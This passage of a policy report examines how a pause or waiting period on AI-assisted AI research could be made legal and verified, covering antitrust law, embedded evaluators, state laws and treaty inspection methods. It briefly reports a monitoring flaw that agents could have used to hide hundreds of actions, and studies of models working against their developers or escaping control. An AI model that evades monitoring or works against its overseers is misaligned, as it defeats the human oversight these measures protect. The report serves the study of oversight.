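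Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, responded in September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse." Exempting the current leaders would make the charge of regulatory capture more serious, because they could legally coordinate while smaller rivals struggled to comply with new rules.

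Officials from the previous administration agree with Ferguson that no exemption is necessary. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before him, says existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not forbid genuine cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, has offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

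These officials are probably right about sharing information on security holes or testing models together. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than people debating a waiver suggest. But being allowed to cooperate on safety does not mean companies may agree to limit the pace of research. Khan's alternative also leaves a gap, because laws on defective products apply mainly to what a company sells, and companies use AI to develop AI internally, before there is a product.

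The antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own supporters to vote down a competing plastic product. The survey's arguments are useful, but it is weak evidence of what antitrust specialists in general believe because the Chamber does not name its experts.

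### What each legal route protects

The quickest formal step is a business review letter. Companies describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A letter would suit a joint testing center with clear rules about what its members may tell one another. But state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and the department can later change its position. One of the Chamber's experts stressed that replies should be prompt, which is important because an AI model can be out of date within months.

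General guidance would help companies that have not asked for a letter. The precedent is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The statement covers information such as the signatures of malicious software and ways to block it, but not prices, output or business plans. Mondaq points out that a similar statement on AI might therefore not settle whether agreements about the pace of development are legal. Courts may find such guidance persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

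The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Felstead wants any new guidelines to specify when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. Under that rule, companies could try to defend a pause in court, although they would still have to overcome the Supreme Court's rejection of safety arguments.

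Informal government approval offers almost no protection from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not escape the Sherman Act by showing that government officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. A White House meeting or a voluntary accord therefore would not make a joint slowdown legal without a statute authorizing it.

Some existing statutes offer limited help. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research venture are judged under the rule of reason and face single rather than triple damages. This could help a shared safety laboratory, but the law generally does not cover promises to hold back other research. The Defense Production Act goes further, giving companies a defense against antitrust claims for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises to meet a threat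 to national defense. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would serve the purpose. The Trump administration could try to use this law for a slowdown, but it opposes one.

Congress could write a new exemption, which would bind courts, states and private plaintiffs as well as the agencies. Its 2015 exemption for cybersecurity protected companies that exchange information about threats, but not exchanges about future competitive plans. A similar law for AI safety could be just as narrow. An exemption for a joint slowdown would have to permit exchanges about future competitive plans, and Congress would need to limit its duration and put someone other than the companies in charge of the terms.

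A government mandate avoids the antitrust problem more completely. If the law requires every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research, companies can comply without agreeing with one another. The mandate also binds developers that would have refused a voluntary agreement. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Until it passes, developers can lobby for it together, but the safest way for them to slow down is for each to decide separately.

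American permission would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment." In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. European law does allow an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and substantial competition remains. Developers could argue that safer AI counts as progress, but they would also have to show that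 nothing milder than a joint slowdown would achieve it.

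## Observing how a company uses its own models

A limit on AI-assisted AI development applies to work inside a company, where outsiders see very little. Compliance is hard to check even when the company is honest and cooperative. Its managers may not know everything that thousands of AI agents did, and they can sincerely disagree with an outsider about which of that work makes future models more capable.

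### Why outsiders see so little

Unlike a public release, a company's internal use of a model has no public starting date and no outside customers who can test the model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR's November study of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated that its progress had sped up by 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

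Outsiders cannot tell what a company is using its chips for. The same data center can serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, and the same model can answer a paying programmer and one of the developer's own researchers. Measuring the data center's electricity use would show how heavily the chips were being used, but not who was using them.

Safety and capability research overlap, so even someone watching an engineer work might not be able to tell which kind the engineer is doing. If the engineer asks a model to repair the software that schedules training runs, the repair helps every safety and capability team that uses the software.

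Apollo Research, an organization that tests whether models deceive their developers, published an early study of companies' internal use of AI, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, in April 2025. Apollo warned that a company could automate its research in private and either lose control of its models or gain enormous power before outsiders noticed. It wanted companies to set rules on who may use an internal model and for what, and to share some of this information with governments. In February 2026, METR began a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

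### What company records can show

Staff and agents normally reach a model through a server, which can record who sent each request, when they sent it and which version of the model answered. This access log is good evidence of whether anyone used a model during a waiting period, but it contains little information about why they used it. To learn the purpose, an observer needs the transcripts, which contain the full requests and answers.

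Transcripts are also incomplete. A request to make code run faster may not mention what the code is for, and an agent may divide one research project into hundreds of small tasks that look unrelated. If a researcher runs a copy of the model directly on research chips, the server has no record of it. Monitoring systems can also have flaws. A pilot review at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

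An access log reveals little beyond how heavily each team uses AI, but transcripts are among a developer's most sensitive records because they contain its code, failed ideas and sometimes customers' data. A reasonable compromise is to let observers search the whole log but read only a sample of transcripts, on the developer's premises.

Compute accounts show how many chip-hours each project used. These should add up to the total the company had available, so an observer can notice when some are missing. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in 14 days. If its accounts cover only 32 million, the rest is equivalent to almost 4,800 chips running the whole time. The observer can then ask about the gap, which broken and idle chips may explain.

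However, the company chooses the project labels. "Inference" (running a finished model) can cover both customers' requests and research agents. The amounts can also be misleading, since a model may need very few chips to suggest a better training method. Compute accounts reveal no techniques, but rivals can learn from them where a developer expects progress. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, METR saw how much training compute Anthropic used in each area and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up.

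Code and experiment histories are the best evidence of whether a model helped to build its successor. Developers usually record who made each change to their code and when, along with the settings and result of each experiment. If the next model uses a new way of filtering its training data, an observer can trace that method back to the person or agent who first tried it. These records may not show the model's contribution if a researcher reads its suggestion, thinks about it over the weekend and writes the code herself.

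These histories are also the most dangerous records to share, because a rival who obtained them would learn which ideas worked and could skip the experiments that failed.

Interviews help observers interpret all these records, because staff can explain what a project was for and which tools they actually use. Staff estimates of how much AI helps are much less reliable. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for similar reasons, including its small sample and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case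 on the risks of automated research. Asking an engineer which model she used for a particular recent job should produce a better answer than asking how productive she would be without AI.

Interviews produce few written records, but an employee can reveal a valuable technique in a sentence. Employees may also fear that talking will put their jobs at risk. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the firings could make others more reluctant to talk, whether or not they were justified.

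An observer who sees only some of the evidence can easily reach the wrong conclusion. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR changed its mind several times about what might slow the company's progress as it received more detailed information, and it still isn't confident in its answer.

### Checking a 14-day wait

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1 and says it kept the model out of capability research until March 15, using it only for safety and security work. An evaluator with good access could check the claim as follows:

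1. Use the compute accounts to confirm when training ended. List every version of the model, including half-trained copies and smaller models trained on its outputs.
2. Check who had permission to use each version, and when those permissions changed.
3. Compare the access log with the compute accounts. If the logged requests should have taken 200,000 chip-hours but the model ran for 260,000, find out what used the other 60,000.
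4. Sort the sessions by project and read a random sample of transcripts.
5. Search the code and experiment histories for anything from these sessions that went into the next model.
6. Ask staff about sessions whose purpose remains unclear.

Step 4 requires fairly little work. Suppose 200 of the 40,000 sessions in the log, or one in 200, were really capability research. A random sample of 600 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, because 1 − (199/200)^600 ≈ 0.95. At ten minutes per transcript, six people could read the sample in two or three days.

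But if there were 100 improper sessions, the same sample would miss all of them more than a fifth of the time, and a single session could produce an important idea. So the evaluator should also select sessions by people who work on pretraining and sessions that produced code for the next model. Both methods work only if reviewers can recognize capability research.

Some uses would remain in dispute even if both sides agreed on every fact:

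- The developer runs the new model through a set of research tasks to find out how dangerous it is. The scores also tell researchers which parts of its training worked.
- On March 10 a researcher asks the model to plan an experiment, which she runs on March 16. The experiment took place after the wait, but the planning did not.
- While looking for security holes in the training software, the model finds and fixes a fault that had been slowing every training run.
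- A pretraining researcher has the model summarize her meetings and answer her email, which leaves her more time for research.

Collecting more records would not settle these cases, because the rule is unclear. The developer and the evaluator could agree on examples in advance and keep a list of rulings. The evaluator could then publish how many sessions fell into each category and how many were in dispute, without revealing any techniques.

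Anthropic has not announced a check like this for its own 14-day rule. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's November essay lets an evaluator judge the line between safety and capability work, but that it does not say anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the model or publish the record. Anthropic's evaluators might struggle with step 5 anyway, because they have no general access to details of model architecture and so may be unable to tell whether some changes made the next model better.

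### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step toward verifying any commitment to slow down. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the process that trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic has gone furthest toward allowing this kind of observation. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

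Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. The team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the team from asking most of its colleagues for help.

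An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automatic checks on new logins and programs, alerts that escalate if nobody resolves them within 12 hours, and security audits at least once a year. A developer that admits an evaluator has to trust the evaluator's defenses as well as its own.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

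Six people may be too few for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could check a well-defined rule such as the 14-day wait, as the sample above suggests, but they could not follow everything that some 30,000 agents do at once.

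OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. They began with the pilot review of its monitoring system, from July 21 to August 11, to which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the two on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. On November 16, two months after Altman promised evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, each with its own task:

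- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will study whether training rewards models for working against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is less than METR proposed, and the two have yet to agree on the scope of another review of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, which studies AI behavior, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
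- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These are useful studies by credible organizations, but thezvi is right that they do not meet Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and may talk only to certain staff. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so none would check compliance with a waiting period if OpenAI adopted one. The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI.

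OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. In December, thezvi wrote that neither company was providing the full employee-like access they had promised, mainly because both have intellectual property to protect.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Developers do give it free use of their models, including for its own research and engineering. This makes METR only modestly dependent on the companies, but it also needs their continued goodwill to get any access to them.

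Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluations, and Anthropic will pay for them directly. The two companies also already run a joint business group, so Accenture could lose far more than one evaluation contract if it embarrassed Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie in an open letter.

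In June, Anthropic proposed a stricter rule. According to The Decoder, every frontier developer would need at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company. A system of ratings and assignments would help decide who evaluates whom, to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. Accenture would probably not qualify under this rule. METR might, but Anthropic chose METR and would have less say in that choice under an assignment system.

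### What evaluators may publish

In the days before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. METR's proposals in response included private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about limits on access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic then announced. The company cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

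OpenAI's terms were stricter at first. The company received a full 61-page report on the summer pilot, while METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Its November agreement with Apollo is better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a conclusion just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings.

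Two of the new restrictions could still keep important facts about internal use from becoming public. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which matter most for AI-assisted AI development.

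Even generous terms can leave the public with little evidence. METR's study of how fast Anthropic is progressing began before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from their work. METR could publish its conclusions freely, but the redactions made readers rely on its judgment far more than METR thought ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

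His argument is reasonable for techniques but much weaker for facts about compliance. Rivals would learn almost nothing useful from the date a model finished training, the date researchers began using it or the number of sessions in dispute. METR's spring study of agents in four companies also suggests that the need for secrecy depends on the question being asked. METR found that, except where its report noted otherwise, no further redactions mattered to its conclusions. It is probably easier to discuss publicly whether agents misbehave than why research is speeding up.

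### Auditors under the White House Accord

Unlike embedded evaluators, the outside auditor in the White House Accord checks that the company's monitoring of its models works, after an internal team has done the same check. The team and the auditor both report to a committee of independent board members, which makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The text singles out computer security, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. It does not mention how much research the company leaves to AI, so a developer could pass its audit while AI did nearly all of its research.

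The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so one company's audit may be much stricter than another's. The signatories do plan to meet regularly to agree on standards.

The accord still has two advantages. It covers four companies besides the two that have promised embedded evaluators, and it gives outsiders a board committee to report to if managers ignore them. The distinction between auditors and evaluators is already becoming less clear, because OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way to comply with the accord.

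### Legal duties to report internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest American law on internal use. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold, according to Lawfare. Under SB 53, these developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing.

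Developers lose little confidentiality by submitting these summaries, which the law exempts from public records requests. But the summaries also reveal little about the pace of research. The law defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. A company that considers this risk low need not report how many agents it runs, how much compute they use or when researchers first used a new model. A 14-day wait could begin and end between two quarterly summaries. The law requires more detailed reports on individual models when a company makes a model available to others, which may be long after its own staff began using it.

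A company can also keep the documents it writes to comply with the law separate from the policy it works by. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a framework that covers sabotage and loss of control and was written to comply with SB 53 and similar rules. It also describes a voluntary policy that reflects what the company considers best practice. Regulators can enforce the framework more easily than the voluntary policy.

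New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's SB 53, but it allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states already require developers to test their models and to publish a safety framework and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wants federal law to also require regular reports on a company's overall risk and regular work with independent evaluators.

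The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market. Its preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, provided the model does not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a research-only model falls outside the act, and a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the developer's next product. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further by asking signatories to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But companies generally do not have to give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model until they put it on the market.

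These rules would not let a regulator determine whether a company had kept to a waiting period. A law that imposed one could require each developer to report when a model finished training, when its staff first used it for capability research, and how much compute it used in between. An embedded evaluator could then check these reports against the company's records.

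## Verifying compliance when a developer may conceal

The checks described so far work only if the developer hands over complete records. A developer that meant to break an agreement could leave some chips out of its records, or do the forbidden work at a site the evaluators don't know about. Rival governments would suspect each other of this, and rival companies might too. Both need checks that still work when the other side is trying to defeat them.

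### What the checks have to achieve

Inspectors must discover a violation while the other parties can still respond. Suppose a rule requires companies to wait 60 days before using a new model in research. If inspectors take six months to find that a company used its model from the first day, the company will already have had the full benefit of cheating.

The checks must also raise few false alarms. Suppose an automated monitor reviews 10,000 research projects, five of which break the rules. If it catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, inspectors receive about 104 reports, of which only four identify real violations. A party that faces repeated false accusations may leave the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, therefore suggests responding to unclear evidence in steps. Inspectors could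 first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand that some chips be left idle or impose partial penalties.

Compliance checks must not reveal trade secrets. A developer that has to show its training methods to a rival's inspectors may lose more by joining the agreement than it would lose if the rival cheated.

Governments have more ways to check compliance than companies do. They can use satellites, spies and search warrants, while a company that spied on a competitor would probably break the law. Rival companies therefore need a government or a trusted third party to do much of the checking.

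### Why research is harder to detect than training

Frontier training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips running for months, in buildings with large power supplies and cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Sales records help, but hundreds of thousands of AI chips, perhaps millions, have no publicly known owner.

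Research experiments can be far smaller. Peter Barnett studied the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half had required less computing power than eight H100s provide (reported in Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

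A researcher can work out a better training method without using any chips, and inspectors will learn of it only if she writes it down, tells someone or tests it. They have a better chance of detecting it later, because a team that wants to advance the frontier eventually has to test its ideas in bigger experiments.

Automating AI research makes it easier to conceal. A secret project today needs skilled people, who are rare and might reveal it. Once AI can do most of the research, the project will mainly need chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher therefore considers secret data centers the hardest challenge for any agreement that limits research.

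### A draft treaty that limits research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty goes much further than a waiting period. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

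The treaty also limits research, because better algorithms would gradually make a limit on compute ineffective. Its drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run of about 4 × 10^22 operations could achieve what once took 10^24.

The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. An international body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

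Half of the innovations Barnett studied would have escaped the treaty's limits on chips. They needed at most half the computing power that the treaty allows outside monitored facilities, and about a tenth of the computation that triggers monitoring. The treaty therefore relies heavily on people to reveal banned research. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so this may be practical.

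The treaty would also require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by denying countries the right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although no member has ever requested one.

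One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. The August 2025 draft says that existing models could probably not do enough research to bring superintelligence much closer. It also predicts that detecting the training of a new model would be much easier than checking what people do with an existing one. METR has since attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of its own models, so a treaty signed today would have to address the harder problem of checking how people use existing models.

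### Finding banned research

Scher's 2026 paper examines how governments could verify the treaty's limits on research. It uses "restricted research" to mean only work that an agreement bans, either because it makes AI more capable or because it would help cheaters avoid detection. The paper does not specify exactly what governments should ban. It lists 28 measures, a few of which prevent violations rather than detect them, and considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, a well-known developer, and academics or other researchers with few resources.

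The first measure against secret projects is to reward and protect whistleblowers. Scher takes the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar program for AI could offer such rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring and chip rentals. Investigators with an international warrant could search a suspect's computers, since researchers usually need to record their experiments. In a sting operation, undercover agents would invite researchers to join a fictitious secret project, or ask chip owners to supply one. People running a real secret project would then find it harder to trust their recruits and suppliers.

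Researchers disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors for verifying compliance. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could help investigators decide where to look, and proposes funding better technology. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it.

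For well-known developers, Scher's first choice is automated code review. An AI system would read the company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations. Inspectors would need to be sure that the system received everything and that nobody could trick it. Developers could also register their research plans in advance, so that a company caught running an unregistered experiment could not claim to have misunderstood the rules. A simpler measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is taking place, but a skilled cheater could easily get around this.

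Inspectors could also look for the results of banned research. A secret laboratory might discover a better training method with a few chips, but it would need a large data center to get the full benefit. If inspectors review the code for every large training run, they may notice a method that nobody knew before the ban.

This works better for a ban on research than for a waiting period. During a waiting period, a developer is still allowed to invent new methods with its staff and older models, so a new method in the next training run proves a violation only if inspectors can show that the newest model helped invent it.

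Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects, and automated reviews of code and prompts to work best for known developers. These are informal judgments, since nobody has tried the measures on AI research. Scher also guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, because most people and investors obey the law. That may be right for companies and universities, but a government running a secret project could exempt its own researchers.

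### Six approaches to verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Each could eventually verify an agreement by itself, and a cheater would have a hard time defeating several at once. Checking work on this scale is easier, however, than finding small experiments.

The first approach uses security features inside the AI chips. One of these, secure boot, restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which model, code and data produced the result. The certificates would be excellent evidence because they could show whether anyone had run the new model during a waiting period, and for what tasks.

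A government could probably defeat the security features in today's chips. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Two other approaches use separate devices, which both sides could examine before installation. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips. Sensors would take measurements such as the chips' power use. Inspectors could then compare these records with the work the developer had declared, and rerun random parts of that work to see whether they got the same results.

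A developer could hide research within the measurement error of the sensors that monitor its data center. If the data center has 100,000 chips and the sensors can be wrong by 2 percent, the developer could hide the work of 2,000 chips, enough to run 250 eight-chip experiments at a time.

The remaining approaches (whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence) depend on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each of them knew about a violation and had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent (1 − 0.99^287). With ten people, it would be about 10 percent. Automating research therefore weakens these methods, because fewer people would know about a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train the AI systems that do engineering work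 to refuse forbidden work and report it, but a cheater could remove that training.

| Approach | What it could show about research | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which model did a job, with what code and data | Early versions exist, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needs development; the best versions require redesigned hardware |
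| Power and other sensors | Whether a large amount of computing is missing from the accounts | Needs sensors and better ways to interpret them |
| Whistleblower programs | What a project was for and who or what did the work | Could start soon |
| Interviews | The same, if staff cannot lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases, hiring and communications | Already in use for other weapons and treaties |

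Chip features and network taps might also work for small jobs, but only on chips that inspectors know about.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that most technical methods need years of research. They think engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. Until such devices are ready, inspectors could often make up for missing technology by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, but this would require much more cooperation from the countries they inspect.

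In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine simpler methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and whether the use is prohibited. They note that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Knowing where the chips are would make secret data centers less likely, but would not by itself show what research the chips were used for.

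### Inspecting research without revealing it

An inspector checking whether a new model helped build its successor may have to read the code that contains the developer's best ideas. Anthropic's evaluators already face this problem, since the company generally withholds its model architecture from them. The problem is more serious between rival countries. The draft treaty would let the United States and China place auditors in high-risk organizations, so each country's auditors could end up working inside the other's AI companies.

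An agreement could bind inspectors to secrecy. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, face criminal penalties for leaks. The draft treaty similarly requires inspectors to protect sensitive information and pass on only what concerns the agreement. But an inspector cannot forget a useful technique, and may later work for a competitor. A government that sends its own inspectors may also want them to report the secrets they learn.

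Inspectors can learn fewer of a company's secrets by asking narrower questions. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of the claims their company has made to inspectors, so that employees can report any false ones. An employee could then report that the company had used its new model too early, and would not need to reveal what the model had discovered.

Automated review goes further by keeping the code away from human inspectors. A program examines the code and returns only a verdict, such as "compliant" or "not compliant." A single verdict reveals very little, but 1,000 carefully chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle extract 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text. Some valuable insights can be stated in a sentence of that length. The developer could limit the number of questions and read them in advance, but seeing them early would also help a dishonest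 developer prepare its answers.

A fixed program can apply only precisely written rules. It could check whether a banned model had run, but would struggle to determine whether repairing a training tool counted as safety work. An AI reviewer could ask follow-up questions, and its operators could erase its memory afterward. But both sides would first have to trust it, and Baker and colleagues are unsure when AI will be reliable enough for this job.

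The verdict is also worthless if the developer can change the program or submit the wrong code. Confidential computing addresses part of this problem. Each side encrypts its information, and a chip releases it only to a program that both have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit. The method still depends on chips that a well-equipped attacker might be able to break into.

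Alternatively, the two sides could guard a small data center together. The inspectors would provide and protect the chips so they could trust the results, and the developer would control what information left the building. Scher and Thiergart say that building computing infrastructure both sides trust is "a tall order."

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. It would sit on every connection between a data center and the outside world and compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passed through. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later choose some at random and require the developer to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check that the data matched the hashes and the declared work. If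 one record in 1,000 were false, checking 3,200 would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one.

This is still only a design, although its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of a secret experiment from leaving the data center unnoticed, but it would not directly stop a developer from running one. Because it monitors only the wires, a researcher inside the building could still read the results and remember them.

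## How algorithmic insights spread between developers

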